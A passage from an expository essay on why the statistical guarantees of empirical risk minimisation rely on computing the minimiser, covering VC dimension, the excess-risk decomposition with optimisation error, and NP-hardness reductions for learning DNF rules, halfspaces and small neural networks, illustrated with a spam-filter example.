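# Why the guarantees of empirical risk minimisation depend on being able to compute the minimiser

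## What empirical risk minimisation is and what it promises

Empirical risk minimisation is the principle of choosing, from a fixed set of candidate prediction rules, one with the lowest average error on the training data. Fitting a line by least squares follows this principle, and training a neural network is usually described as aiming at it. Since the late 1960s, statisticians and computer scientists have worked out how much training data a learner needs before low error on that data implies low error on new cases. Their results apply to a learner that has already found the best rule on the training data. Finding that rule is a separate, computational problem, and for many simple sets of rules nobody knows a fast way to solve it.

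### Loss, risk and the minimiser

Take a mail provider that wants a program to mark incoming messages as spam or not spam. It represents each email by a list x of d numbers, for instance how often each of d chosen words occurs in it. It also has m past emails that users have labelled y = +1 (spam) or y = −1 (not spam). A predictor h is any function from such lists to labels. One simple kind is the halfspace, which gives each word a weight, adds up the weights times the counts, adds a constant b, and outputs the sign of the total:

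h(x) = sign(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d·x_d + b).

Each email is a point in d-dimensional space. The points where the total is zero form a hyperplane (a line, if there are only two words), and the predictor labels every email on one side of it as spam.

A loss function assigns a number to each prediction. The 0-1 loss is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, so a job offer sent to the spam folder counts the same as an advertisement that reaches the inbox. The risk R(h) of a predictor h is its expected loss on a new email from the same source as the training data, which under the 0-1 loss is the probability that h mislabels that email. The provider cannot compute the risk because it does not know the probability distribution its emails come from. It can compute the empirical risk R̂(h), the average loss over the m training emails, which here is the fraction that h mislabels.

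Low empirical risk alone is worth nothing. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014), in *Understanding Machine Learning*, describe a filter that stores every email users have marked as spam and flags only exact copies. Its empirical risk is zero unless users gave identical emails different labels, yet it lets through every spam message with new wording. To rule out such predictors, the learner commits itself, before it sees any data, to a hypothesis class H: a set of predictors from which it will choose, such as all halfspaces over d words. An empirical risk minimiser (ERM) is then any predictor ĥ in H for which

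R̂(ĥ) ≤ R̂(h) for every h in H.

Empirical risk usually has more than one minimiser. With halfspaces, a small change in the weights often alters no prediction on the sample, so a whole region of weights attains the minimum.

The excess risk of ĥ is R(ĥ) minus the lowest risk attainable in H. If the best halfspace mislabels 4% of new email and the learned one mislabels 6%, the excess risk is 0.02. In the realisable setting, some predictor in the class makes no errors, so an ERM has empirical risk zero. The agnostic setting doesn't assume such a predictor exists. It is more realistic for email, because a spam message and a friend's joke can have identical word counts, and then no function of the counts labels both correctly.

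### Why a sample average can stand in for the risk

The theory assumes that the training emails come independently from one fixed source, the same source that will produce future emails. (Spammers who change their wording violate this.) Fix one halfspace h before looking at any data. Each training email is then a trial on which h errs with probability R(h), so the average of m trials has expectation exactly R(h), and the law of large numbers brings it closer as m grows. Hoeffding's inequality gives the rate. For a loss between 0 and 1,

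P( |R̂(h) − R(h)| > ε ) ≤ 2·exp(−2mε²).

With a sample of 1,000 emails, the chance that the error rate on the sample differs from the true error rate by more than 0.05 is at most 1.4%. This bound does not depend on the number of words or the distribution of emails.

The inequality covers a predictor chosen in advance, but the learner chooses an ERM because it did well on this sample. Suppose 1,000 people each label ten emails by tossing a coin. Each person has a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting all ten right, but the chance that at least one of them does is about 62%. The best performer will therefore probably have a perfect record on those ten emails, even though their risk is one half.

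Vapnik and Chervonenkis (1971), in *On the Uniform Convergence of Relative Frequencies of Events to Their Probabilities*, posed the problem in general form: when does a single sample give good estimates for a whole class of events at once? For a finite class the answer needs only the union bound, the rule that the probability of at least one of several events is no more than the sum of their probabilities. Add up Hoeffding's bound over all |H| predictors, and the chance that any of them has a gap above ε is at most 2|H|·exp(−2mε²). That chance falls to δ or below once

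m ≥ ln(2|H|/δ) / (2ε²).

The number of emails needed grows only with the logarithm of the size of the class. Estimating one predictor's risk to within 0.05 with 99% confidence takes about 1,060 emails. Estimating the risks of all 2¹⁰⁰ predictors in a class at once, with the same accuracy and confidence, takes about 14,900.

The difference R(h) − R̂(h) is the generalisation gap of h. A class H has the uniform convergence property if, for every accuracy ε and failure probability δ, there is a sample size, the same for all distributions, at which the gaps of all h in H lie within ±ε simultaneously with probability at least 1 − δ. When every gap is within ±ε/2, any ERM has excess risk at most ε, because estimation error can contribute twice, once for the chosen predictor and once for the best one. With the 14,900 emails, the excess risk is therefore at most 0.1.

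The same class needs far fewer emails in the realisable setting, where one mistake is enough to rule out a predictor. A predictor with risk above ε makes no mistakes on m emails with probability at most (1 − ε)^m, which is less than exp(−εm). By the union bound, ln(|H|/δ)/ε emails are therefore enough, or about 740 for a risk of at most 0.1.

### Infinite classes and the VC dimension

Halfspaces have real-valued weights, so there are infinitely many of them and the sum in the union bound is infinite. One crude fix relies on the fact that a computer stores each weight in, say, 64 bits. A class with d parameters then has at most 2^(64d) members, and Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David derive from this that (128d + 2·ln(2/δ))/ε² examples are sufficient. This bound is usable, but it depends on how precisely a particular machine stores numbers.

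Vapnik and Chervonenkis measured a class by how many different labellings of a given set of emails it can produce, because two halfspaces that assign the same labels have the same empirical risk on that set. The VC dimension, named after them, is the size of the largest set of points that the class can label in every possible way. Lines in the plane can label the corners of a triangle in all eight ways, but they cannot label any set of four points in every possible way. If one point lies within the triangle formed by the other three, no line separates it from them. Otherwise the four points form a quadrilateral, and no line separates one diagonal pair from the other. The VC dimension of halfspaces in the plane is therefore 3.

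The VC dimension of halfspaces in d dimensions is d + 1. An example with emails shows that it is at least d + 1. The points are an empty message and d messages that each contain a different one of the d counted words once. For any choice of labels, the halfspace classifies all d + 1 messages correctly if b is half the label of the empty message and each word's weight is the label of the message containing it. The other half of the proof shows that no set of d + 2 points can be classified correctly for every choice of labels. A halfspace spam filter that counts 10,000 words therefore has a VC dimension of 10,001.

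The VC dimension often equals the number of parameters, but not always. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David give a class on the real line, built from the function sin(θx), that has one parameter θ but infinite VC dimension, because choosing a large enough θ lets the sine wave fit any labels on suitably chosen points.

A finite VC dimension matters because of what happens on larger samples. Vapnik and Chervonenkis proved that the number of labellings a class can produce on m points either equals 2^m for every m or grows no faster than a fixed power of m, with nothing in between. On 100 points in the plane, where 2¹⁰⁰ labellings exist, halfspaces can produce at most 166,751. Write g(m) for the largest number of labellings the class can produce on m points. Their theorem is that, for m ≥ 2/ε², the chance of a gap above ε anywhere in the class is at most

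4·g(2m)·exp(−ε²m/8).

The proof replaces the unknown risk with the error rate on a second, imaginary sample of m points. The class can label the combined 2m points in at most g(2m) ways, so the union bound runs over those labellings instead of over infinitely many predictors. If g grows like a power of m, the exponentially decaying factor in the bound shrinks faster than g(2m) grows, and the bound goes to zero. Vapnik and Chervonenkis had the results in draft in July 1966, announced them in 1968 and published the full proofs in 1971.

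When a class has infinite VC dimension, no method can learn it. For any method and sample size, there is a data distribution that some predictor in the class labels perfectly, but on which the method still has a risk of at least 1/8 with probability at least 1/7.

### The classical promise

Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues, in *Learnability and the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension* (1989), turned this into a theorem about learning. In the realisable setting, they proved, a class is learnable to any accuracy, from a sample whose size does not depend on the source, if and only if its VC dimension v is finite. (The theorem sets aside a few trivial classes and some ill-behaved ones.) Moreover, any method that always returns a predictor from the class with no errors on the sample will do, given

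max( (4/ε)·log₂(2/δ), (8v/ε)·log₂(13/ε) )

examples. For halfspaces over 100 words, a risk of at most 0.1 and 99% confidence, this comes to about 57,000 emails, and twice as many words need roughly twice as many emails. The constants are generous, but the proportion is about right. Ehrenfeucht et al., in *A General Lower Bound on the Number of Examples Needed for Learning*, showed that every learner needs a number of examples of the order of v/ε + (1/ε)·ln(1/δ) in the worst case, which falls short of the upper bound only by a factor logarithmic in 1/ε.

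The agnostic version has the same shape with ε squared. For classification under the 0-1 loss there is a constant C such that, whatever the source of the data, a sample of

C·(v + ln(1/δ)) / ε²

examples gives every empirical risk minimiser an excess risk of at most ε, with probability at least 1 − δ. The word "every" is important. It does not matter which of the tied halfspaces the learner returns, or how it came by it. No other method could manage with substantially less data either, since Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David state a matching lower bound, up to the constant, that holds for all learners.

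The guarantee is only that ERM will do nearly as well as the best predictor in the class. If the best halfspace mislabels a fifth of all email, an ERM with a tiny excess risk mislabels about a fifth too. The guarantee also has to hold for every source of data, so the sample sizes it gives can be far larger than necessary. Wu and Yang (2026), in *Non-Asymptotic Estimates of the Minimal Risk in Statistical Learning*, restate the v/ε² rule for bounded losses in general, and add that VC bounds are not necessarily informative for deep learning. The VC dimension of a neural network is at least of the order of its number of parameters times its number of layers. The networks they have in mind have between 10⁹ and 10¹³ parameters, and few training sets are larger than that.

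### What "the predictor that minimises" leaves open

The definition of an ERM states a property that a predictor must have but gives no method for finding such a predictor, just as "the shortest route through these forty cities" describes a route without supplying it. In a 1991 paper, Vapnik divided the solution of an applied problem into three steps: state the problem mathematically, formulate a general principle for solving it, and develop an algorithm from the principle. He wrote that the third step takes the most effort in most fields. He thought learning theory had plenty of algorithms but no clear principle, and his paper covers the first two steps.

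The proof by Blumer and colleagues needs a rule that picks a predictor from the class that makes no errors on the sample. Their rule puts all the predictors in a suitable order and takes the first that fits. For halfspaces with real-valued weights, the existence of such an order rests on the axiom of choice, which gives no way of writing the order down. They say that at this stage they are not concerned with whether the rule is computable, and they consider running time only afterwards. They chose to separate these questions, whereas the computer scientist Leslie Valiant, who introduced this model of learning in 1984, had required a fast algorithm as part of the definition.

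For a finite class, the obvious method is to compute the empirical risk of every member and keep the one with the lowest. If 100 bits are enough to describe any predictor in the class, the class has 2¹⁰⁰ members, or about 10³⁰. The theorem requires only 14,900 emails for this class, but a machine that tested a billion billion predictors per second would need about 40,000 years to test them all. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David make the same comparison for the class of all computer programs up to 1,000 bits long, which requires a modest amount of data but contains more programs than there are atoms in the visible universe.

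Computer scientists call an algorithm efficient if its running time is at most a polynomial in the size of the input, such as n² or n³. Exhaustive search is not efficient, because each extra bit in the description doubles the work. The class P consists of the yes-or-no problems that some efficient algorithm solves. The class NP consists of those for which an efficient algorithm can check a proposed solution, whether or not anyone can find one quickly. "Is there a halfspace that makes at most 50 errors on these emails?" belongs to NP, since anyone given the weights can count the errors. A problem is NP-hard if an efficient algorithm for it would yield an efficient algorithm for every problem in NP. Most researchers believe that no efficient algorithm for an NP-hard problem exists, which is equivalent to the unproved conjecture that P and NP differ. NP-hardness concerns the worst inputs, so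 particular inputs may still be easy.

Researchers usually measure a learner's running time against the number of features d, the accuracy 1/ε and the confidence 1/δ, rather than the size of the training set, because a larger set does not make learning harder when the learner can ignore the surplus. They also require the finished predictor to label new cases quickly, because otherwise a learner could return the raw training data with an instruction to do the minimisation later and count as instantaneous.

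Minimising empirical risk over halfspaces is already hard by this standard. The learner has to try only one halfspace for each labelling of the sample that halfspaces can produce, rather than infinitely many weights. But with 100 words and 57,000 emails, the number of such labellings can exceed 10³⁰⁰, and it grows exponentially with the number of words. If some halfspace fits the sample perfectly, faster methods can find it without this search. Otherwise, finding the halfspace with the fewest errors is NP-hard.

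## Where the guarantee uses the minimiser

A mail provider that cannot compute an empirical risk minimiser will still deploy a spam filter, using a fast heuristic to find one. The heuristic might, for instance, start from a random halfspace and change one weight at a time until no single change reduces the number of errors. Part of the classical guarantee covers the resulting filter, but part of it may not. The proof uses the minimiser in only one step, so going through it line by line distinguishes the two parts.

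### The proof, line by line

Write h* for the predictor in H with the lowest risk, and h̃ for the predictor that the algorithm returned, whatever the algorithm was. (If no predictor attains the lowest risk, one that comes arbitrarily close can stand in for h*.) The excess risk of h̃ is R(h̃) − R(h*). Adding and subtracting the two empirical risks splits it into three differences:

R(h̃) − R(h*) = [R(h̃) − R̂(h̃)] + [R̂(h̃) − R̂(h*)] + [R̂(h*) − R(h*)].

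The first bracket is the generalisation gap of h̃, the second is the training error of h̃ minus that of h*, and the third is the generalisation gap of h* with its sign reversed. The equation is an algebraic identity, so it holds for any two predictors.

Suppose the sample is large enough for uniform convergence, so that the gaps of all predictors in H lie within ±ε. The first bracket is then at most ε. The proof needs uniform convergence here because the algorithm chose h̃ by looking at the sample. The third bracket is also at most ε, but Hoeffding's inequality would be enough to show this, since h* depends on the source of the emails and not on the sample. Both bounds hold for any h̃ in H, however high its error.

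The middle bracket is at most zero if h̃ is an ERM, because an ERM's training error is no higher than that of any predictor in H, including h*. The three bounds add up to an excess risk of at most 2ε. Chewi (2026) writes the same three differences in *Lectures on Optimization*, with "≤ 0" under the middle one.

For an algorithm that does not find the minimum, let ρ be the optimisation error, the amount by which the training error of h̃ exceeds the lowest training error in the class. The training error of h* cannot be below that minimum, so the middle bracket is at most ρ, and

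R(h̃) ≤ R(h*) + 2ε + ρ.

Each percentage point of training error above the minimum can add a full percentage point of risk. When all the gaps are zero and h* has the lowest training error, the excess risk is exactly ρ.

The middle bracket is at most zero whenever h̃ does at least as well as h* on the training emails, which is a slightly weaker condition than exact minimisation. Suppose the best halfspace for future email mislabels 4.3% of the sample, while the halfspace with the lowest training error, which also fits some accidents of that sample, mislabels 3.8%. An algorithm that stops at 4.1% has not reached the minimum, but it still gets the full guarantee of 2ε. The provider cannot make use of the weaker condition because it does not know h*, but a theorist sometimes can. *Error Analysis of Deep Learning* (Jiao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes proofs that construct a good neural network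 on paper and then compare the training algorithm's output with that network instead of with the minimiser. These proofs apply to a special architecture, a weighted sum of many separate small networks.

### Two guarantees

Uniform convergence by itself gives a bound on risk:

R(h) ≤ R̂(h) + ε for every h in H.

This bound holds however the provider obtained the halfspace h, whether by minimising, using a heuristic, guessing, or taking it from someone who had seen the training data. The only conditions are that the provider fixed the class before seeing the sample and that h belongs to that class. The provider can compute everything on the right-hand side.

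The comparison with the best predictor in the class, R(h̃) ≤ R(h*) + 2ε + ρ, is useful only when ρ is small. Textbooks usually state it for an empirical risk minimiser, where ρ is zero and both guarantees hold. This makes it easy to apply the comparison by mistake to the output of a heuristic, to which only the bound on risk applies.

Consider a class of a million predictors, a sample of 10,000 emails and a confidence of 95%. Solving the finite-class formula for ε gives

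ε = √( ln(2 · 10⁶ / 0.05) / 20,000 ) ≈ 0.030.

A heuristic returns a filter that mislabels 1,200 of the 10,000 emails, a training error of 12%. The filter's risk is at most about 15%, and the provider can state this bound without knowing how the heuristic works.

How the filter compares with the best one in the class depends on the lowest training error in the class, which the heuristic did not return. If that error is 11.5%, then ρ is half a percentage point and the excess risk is at most about 6.4 points, close to the 5.9-point bound for an exact minimiser. If it is 3%, then ρ is 9 points and the excess risk may reach about 15 points. In that second case, an exact minimiser would have a risk of at most 6%, whereas the heuristic's filter has a risk of at least 9%. The provider's filter would then make at least 50% more mistakes than one it could have had from the same class and data. The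 provider sees the same filter and the same 1,200 errors in both cases, so it cannot tell from them which case it is in.

*Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts* puts this in the form of an equation.

In the identity from that 2020 paper, the risk of the output is the sum of the lowest training error in the class, the optimisation error and the generalisation gap. The observed training error is the sum of the first two terms. An observed training error of 12 could be a lowest error of 11.5 plus an optimisation error of 0.5, or 3 plus 9, and the provider can't tell which from the sum alone.

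Fresh data does not help with this. If the provider tests the finished filter on another 10,000 labelled emails, Hoeffding's inequality for a single predictor puts the measured error rate within about 1.4 points of the true one. This is a better estimate of the risk of h̃ than the training sample gave, but it provides no information about h*.

### Lower bounds on the minimum

The provider can bound the optimisation error ρ by proving that every predictor in the class has a training error of at least some number L, since ρ is then at most R̂(h̃) − L. Setting L = 0 always works, because training error cannot be negative. A heuristic that reaches a training error of 0.5% therefore has an optimisation error of at most 0.5 percentage points, and the provider can still claim the comparison with the best predictor. The difficulty arises when the training error is well above zero and the provider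 cannot tell whether the class, the data or the search is the cause.

The data sometimes give a slightly better lower bound on the minimum. If the 10,000 emails include 150 pairs with identical word counts and opposite labels, every predictor misclassifies at least one email in each pair. The minimum is then at least 1.5%, and the heuristic's ρ is at most 10.5 points instead of 12. Systematic methods can compute tight lower bounds for convex losses, but the 0-1 loss is not convex.

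With only a million predictors, the provider could try them all, since a computer can easily make the ten billion predictions required. With 2¹⁰⁰ predictors and the same 10,000 emails, ε rises only from 0.030 to 0.060, and the heuristic's training error of 12% still guarantees a risk of at most 18%. But the provider can no longer try every predictor, so it loses the simplest way to find ρ.

Some exact algorithms avoid trying every predictor. He and Little give one for halfspaces in *An efficient, provably optimal, practical algorithm for the 0-1 loss linear classification*, and note that none of the usual approximate methods is guaranteed to find the minimum when no halfspace fits the data perfectly. In *Deep-ICE*, He, Miao and Little present the first algorithm that provably minimises the number of misclassifications for neural networks with one hidden layer, and use it to obtain exact solutions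 on small datasets. Its worst-case running time is of the order of N^(DK+1) for N examples, D features and K hidden neurons. With 100 examples, that is 10¹⁰ steps for two features and two neurons, and 10²⁰² for ten of each. For a network of any practical size, a low training error is therefore usually the only evidence that ρ is small.

### How small the optimisation error needs to be

The bound 2ε + ρ is a sum, so there is little point in making one part much smaller than the other. *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning* (Bottou and Bousquet, 2007) builds a theory of learning on this observation. It splits the difference in risk between the learned predictor and the best predictor of any kind, inside the class or outside it, into three parts. The approximation error is the risk of the best predictor in the class minus that of the best predictor of any kind. The estimation error is the risk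 of the ERM minus that of the best predictor in the class. The optimisation error is the risk of the learned predictor minus that of the ERM.

That last quantity is a difference in risk, whereas ρ is a difference in empirical risk, and the two can even have opposite signs. Rosenberg (2018), in *Excess Risk Decomposition*, notes that the difference in risk can be negative, which happens when an imperfect search lands on a predictor that does better on new data than the ERM does. The difference in empirical risk cannot be negative, by the definition of a minimum. Bottou and Bousquet connected the two with the argument given above. For predictors that are linear in d parameters, with a bounded loss that changes at a limited rate, they showed that the estimation and optimisation errors together are on average at most

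c · (ρ + √(d/m)),

where m is the number of examples and c is a constant.

In the million-predictor example, the statistical part of the bound, 2ε, is 5.9 points. Reducing ρ from 1 point to a tenth of a point lowers the total from 6.9 to 6.0. Reducing ρ a further hundredfold would lower it by less than another tenth of a point, whereas using four times as many emails would lower it by about 3 points. Chewi likewise advises optimising convex losses only to an accuracy of order 1/√m, because the statistical error is already that large.

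Less optimisation error is acceptable when the statistical error is smaller. In the realisable setting, Bottou and Bousquet replace √(d/m) with a term of order (d/m)·log(m/d). For the million predictors and 10,000 emails, the statistical error is then about 0.17 points. An optimisation error of 1 point, which made little difference before, is now about six times as large.

They then asked what a learner should do with a limited number of examples and limited computing time. If the examples run out first (small-scale learning), the learner can make ρ negligible and the classical theory applies. If time runs out first (large-scale learning), a less accurate optimiser that processes more examples may produce a better predictor. They compared gradient descent, which uses every training example to compute each weight update, with stochastic gradient descent, which uses one randomly chosen example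 at a time. For convex losses, the number of steps needed grows with log(1/ρ) for gradient descent and with 1/ρ for the stochastic version. Making ρ a hundred times smaller therefore adds a fixed number of steps to gradient descent but multiplies the number of stochastic steps by a hundred.

Stochastic gradient descent is clearly worse than gradient descent at minimising empirical risk, but better at learning in their analysis. To cut the excess risk to a tenth, stochastic gradient descent needs about ten times its original computing time. Gradient descent needs more than a hundred times its original computing time when the statistical error shrinks only as 1/√m, because it has to go through all the extra examples at every step.

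A larger class has a smaller approximation error and usually a larger estimation error. *Modern Methods in Associative Memory* (2025) adds that with fixed computing resources, a larger class can also mean a larger optimisation error. A provider that replaces halfspaces with a richer class but keeps the same computers may therefore get a worse filter, even with unlimited training emails.

This trade-off assumes that the learner can reliably make ρ smaller by computing for longer. That is true for the convex losses that Bottou and Bousquet's rates assume. For neural networks, as Jiao and colleagues explain, the empirical risk is generally not a convex function of the weights, and an algorithm may reach a stationary point, where no small adjustment yields a first-order improvement, while the risk is still far above its minimum. Two of the three kinds of analysis in their review deal with this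 by setting the optimisation error to zero. They prove bounds for a network that minimises the empirical risk, without specifying how to compute it, and the bounds apply to a trained network only if its ρ is small.

### Additive and multiplicative approximation

The optimisation error ρ is an additive quantity: the training error found minus the lowest one possible. Computer scientists often prove a multiplicative guarantee instead, for example that an algorithm's training error is at most twice the minimum. Running this through the three brackets, with uniform convergence as before, gives

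R(h̃) ≤ 2·R(h*) + 3ε.

More data shrinks the second term but not the first. If the best halfspace mislabels 0.1% of email, the error rate of the algorithm's halfspace approaches 0.2% at worst, which is acceptable. That limit rises to 8% if the best halfspace mislabels 4%, and to 40% if it mislabels 20%. Once the lowest training error reaches 25%, the guarantee is useless, because a filter that gives every email the more common label is wrong at most half the time and so already satisfies it.

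When the minimum training error is near zero, a multiplicative guarantee is instead the stronger one. If some halfspace fits the sample perfectly, every multiple of the minimum is also zero, so an algorithm with a multiplicative guarantee must find a perfect fit. An algorithm guaranteed only to come within one percentage point of the minimum may return a halfspace with a training error of 1%.

An approximation ratio also depends on whether it compares errors or correct labels. The heuristic with a training error of 12%, in a class whose minimum is 3%, makes four times as many errors as necessary. It also labels 88% of the training examples correctly where 97% was possible, which is more than nine tenths of the optimum. The two ratios differ greatly, although ρ is 9 percentage points under either measure. A claim that an algorithm comes within some factor of the optimum therefore means little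 unless it specifies which quantity the factor multiplies.

Even the multiplicative guarantee on errors can be computationally hard to achieve. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David report that exact minimisation is NP-hard in the agnostic setting for many common classes, including axis-aligned rectangles, and that for most of these classes it is also NP-hard to get within some constant factor greater than 1 of the minimum.

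### Whether exactness matters

The bound does not require an exact minimiser. A learner with 10,000 emails loses almost nothing by accepting an optimisation error of a fraction of a percentage point, and the hardness of finding the best halfspace would not matter if a nearly best one were easy to find.

Small additive errors can, however, be as hard to reach as exact minimisation. Under the 0-1 loss, the training error on m emails is a whole number of mistakes divided by m, so any halfspace whose training error is less than 1/m above the minimum is itself a minimiser. An efficient algorithm would normally be one that reaches any requested additive error ρ in time polynomial in 1/ρ and the size of the data. Given a ρ just below 1/m, such an algorithm returns an exact minimiser in polynomial time. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David set a version of this argument as an exercise for the realisable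 setting. They treat the training set itself as the source of the data and run an efficient proper learner, one that must output a predictor from the class, with a target risk below 1/m. Each training email has probability at least 1/m under that source, so a predictor that meets the target makes no mistakes on the training set.

Guaranteeing an accuracy of about 1/√m, which is what the learner wants, is no easier than guaranteeing 1/m on every possible training set. For 10,000 emails, the first tolerance is 100 errors and the second is a single error. Take 100 emails for which the best halfspace is hard to find, and copy each of them 100 times. Every halfspace has the same training error on the resulting 10,000 emails as on the original 100, but errors now come in batches of 100. An algorithm guaranteed to come within fewer than 100 errors of the minimum must therefore find the minimum exactly,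 which solves the original problem. The same construction works for any number of emails, and a looser tolerance, such as 3/√m or √(d/m), only requires more copies. Since finding the halfspace with the fewest errors is NP-hard, no efficient algorithm can guarantee an optimisation error below the statistical error on every training set unless P equals NP.

Real email does not arrive in batches of identical copies, and a heuristic may well come close to the minimum on a provider's data, though the provider would have no general way to confirm this. The copying argument also does not rule out an algorithm that stays within a fixed tolerance of the minimum, say one percentage point, however large the training set grows. Ruling out this weaker guarantee takes a different kind of proof.

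## Why finding the minimiser can be intractable

Researchers use a reduction to show that a minimisation problem is hard. They take a problem already known to be NP-hard, translate each instance of it into a training set, and prove that a best predictor for that training set reveals the answer. An efficient minimiser would then solve the original problem efficiently. Pitt and Valiant did this for a simple kind of logical rule in *Computational Limitations on Learning from Examples* (1988).

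### Fitting a rule by colouring a graph

Suppose the spam filter records only whether each word occurs in an email (1) or not (0). A term is an AND of such conditions, for example "contains *prize* and *transfer* but not *invoice*". A 3-term DNF (disjunctive normal form) is an OR of three terms, so it marks an email as spam if at least one of them holds. Over n words there are at most 27ⁿ such rules, since each word can appear in each term plainly, negated or not at all. The class needs little data, because the bound for finite classes in the realisable setting implies that about 3,340 emails are enough to learn a rule over 100 words with risk at most 0.1 and 99% confidence.

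The hard problem is graph 3-colouring. A graph is a set of vertices with edges joining some pairs of them. A 3-colouring gives each vertex one of three colours so that no edge joins two vertices of the same colour. Deciding whether a graph has a 3-colouring is NP-hard.

To turn a graph into training data, let each vertex stand for a word. Each vertex contributes one spam email, which contains every word except its own. Each edge contributes one legitimate email, which lacks exactly the two words at its ends. Take a graph with four vertices and an edge between every pair except 1 and 4:

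| Comes from | Words 1 to 4 | Label |
|---|---|---|
| vertex 1 | 0 1 1 1 | spam |
| vertex 2 | 1 0 1 1 | spam |
| vertex 3 | 1 1 0 1 | spam |
| vertex 4 | 1 1 1 0 | spam |
| edge 1–2 | 0 0 1 1 | not spam |
| edge 1–3 | 0 1 0 1 | not spam |
| edge 2–3 | 1 0 0 1 | not spam |
| edge 2–4 | 1 0 1 0 | not spam |
| edge 3–4 | 1 1 0 0 | not spam |

We can colour vertices 1 and 4 red, vertex 2 blue and vertex 3 green, then write one term for each colour that requires every word whose vertex does *not* have that colour. The red term is "word 2 and word 3", the blue term is "words 1, 3 and 4", and the green term is "words 1, 2 and 4". The email for vertex 1 lacks only word 1, which the red term doesn't require, so the red term marks it as spam. In the same way, each other vertex email satisfies the term for its vertex's colour. An edge email lacks two words whose vertices have different colours, so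 every term requires at least one of the missing words and none marks the email as spam. The rule therefore fits all nine emails.

The converse has to hold for any rule that fits, including rules that look nothing like these three terms. Juba and Lu (2015) write out the reduction for graph colouring in their lecture notes, *Theory of Artificial Intelligence & Machine Learning*, and argue as follows. Number the three terms of the rule, and give each vertex the number of some term that its spam email satisfies. Suppose an edge joined vertices i and j with the same number, so both their emails satisfy the same term T. T can't require word i, because the email for i lacks it, and can't forbid word i, because the email for j contains it. The edge's email differs from the email for j only in word i, so it also satisfies T, and the rule marks a legitimate email as spam. This contradicts the assumption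 that the rule fits, so the numbers are a proper 3-colouring.

If we add an edge between vertices 1 and 4, the training set gains a tenth email, 0 1 1 0, labelled as legitimate. All four vertices then need different colours, so no 3-term DNF fits the ten emails. This is easy to see with four vertices, but no known efficient method can always tell whether three colours are enough for a graph with thousands of vertices.

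Pitt and Valiant then extended the result from fitting to learning by drawing the learner's examples from the training set itself, as described earlier for proper learners. Because a learner may be randomised, they have to assume that no efficient randomised algorithm solves NP-hard problems, which is slightly stronger than assuming P ≠ NP. They also point out that the search is the only obstacle, because if P equalled NP, a learner could draw a modest sample and find a rule that fits it in polynomial time.

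Their theorem covers every fixed number of terms from two upwards. For two terms, the source problem is set splitting, the problem of colouring the elements of a set with two colours so that no subset in a given list is all one colour. For k of at least 4, learning a k-term rule stays hard even if the learner may answer with 2k − 3 terms, so a 10-term rule is still hard to learn with 17 terms. A learner that may answer with a different kind of formula does avoid the colouring problem.

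### Halfspaces with and without noise

For halfspaces, whether the minimiser can be found efficiently depends on whether some halfspace classifies every training email correctly. If one does, each email gives one linear inequality in the unknown weights w and offset b, yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) ≥ 1, where w·x is the sum of weights times counts. Linear programming, the standard method for systems of linear inequalities, finds a solution in polynomial time (Guruswami and Raghavendra, 2009, *Hardness of Learning Halfspaces with Noise*). A filter with 100 words and 57,000 training emails has 101 unknowns and 57,000 inequalities, a routine size for linear programming.

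Restricting the weights of a halfspace can make it harder to find one that fits the data. Pitt and Valiant considered rules of the form "spam if at least 5 of these 12 words occur", which are halfspaces whose weights are all 0 or 1. Finding such a rule that fits the data is NP-hard even when one exists, although the class is smaller than the class of all halfspaces and needs no more data.

If no halfspace fits, solving the linear program shows only that the inequalities have no common solution. The learner then has to choose which emails to misclassify, and there are exponentially many ways to choose them. Höffgen, Simon and Van Horn proved in 1995 that finding the halfspace with the fewest errors is NP-hard. This can be shown by a reduction from another NP-hard graph problem, finding the largest independent set in a graph. An independent set is a set of vertices no two of which share an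 edge.

Again let each vertex stand for a word. The training set has

- one spam email for each vertex, containing only that word;
- one legitimate email for each edge, containing only the two words at its ends;
- as many copies of an empty legitimate email as there are vertices.

Suppose a halfspace labels the empty email correctly, so its constant b is negative, and also labels the one-word emails for i and j correctly, so wᵢ + b and wⱼ + b are positive. The total for the email containing both words is wᵢ + wⱼ + b = (wᵢ + b) + (wⱼ + b) − b, a sum of three positive numbers. The halfspace therefore marks that email as spam, which is an error if an edge joins i and j. Removing one endpoint of each such edge from the vertices whose one-word emails are labelled correctly leaves an independent set. Each removal corresponds to a mislabelled edge email, so the halfspace makes at least as many errors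 as there are vertices outside the largest independent set. A halfspace that mislabels the empty email makes even more errors, because it mislabels every copy. Giving weight 1 to the words in the largest independent set and −1 to the rest, with b = −½, achieves the bound. In the four-vertex graph the largest independent set is {1, 4}, and the best halfspace makes two errors on 13 emails. Anyone who could compute the minimum number of errors could subtract it from the number of vertices to get the size of the largest independent set.

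That reduction shows that exact minimisation is hard, and the copying argument extends the result to tolerances that shrink as the data grow. This leaves open whether an efficient algorithm could always come within, say, five percentage points of the minimum. Guruswami and Raghavendra settled this question in 2006, as did a second group independently. Suppose we are given labelled examples whose features are all 0 or 1, and promised that some halfspace labels at least a fraction 1 − ε of them correctly. They proved that, for any constants ε > 0 and δ > 0, finding a halfspace that labels a fraction ½ + δ of the examples correctly is NP-hard.

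So if some halfspace is right on 99% of the examples, no efficient algorithm is guaranteed to find one that is right on 51%, unless P equals NP. These percentages stay fixed as the numbers of features and examples grow without limit. The theorem covers every fixed ε > 0, but when ε = 0, linear programming can efficiently find a halfspace that is right on every example. The theorem applies only to algorithms that output a halfspace. The figure of one half can't be improved, because one of the two constant predictors, "always spam" or "never spam", is right at least half the time.

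The theorem rules out every useful fixed tolerance. If an algorithm were guaranteed to come within 40 percentage points of the lowest training error, then on data where the best halfspace errs on 1%, it would return one that errs on at most 41%, which the theorem excludes. The theorem also rules out multiplicative guarantees. An algorithm that made at most a thousand times the minimum number of errors would be right on at least 75% of the examples whenever the best halfspace errs on 0.025%. A later theorem shows that the problem remains hard even if the nearly perfect rule is an AND of features, which is much simpler than a general halfspace.

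### Neural networks

Training a neural network to the exact minimum is hard even for networks far smaller than any in use. Blum and Rivest (1992) showed that it is NP-complete to decide whether a network of three threshold units, two hidden and one output, can fit a training set perfectly. Each hidden unit is a halfspace, and if a single halfspace can fit the data perfectly, it is easy to find.

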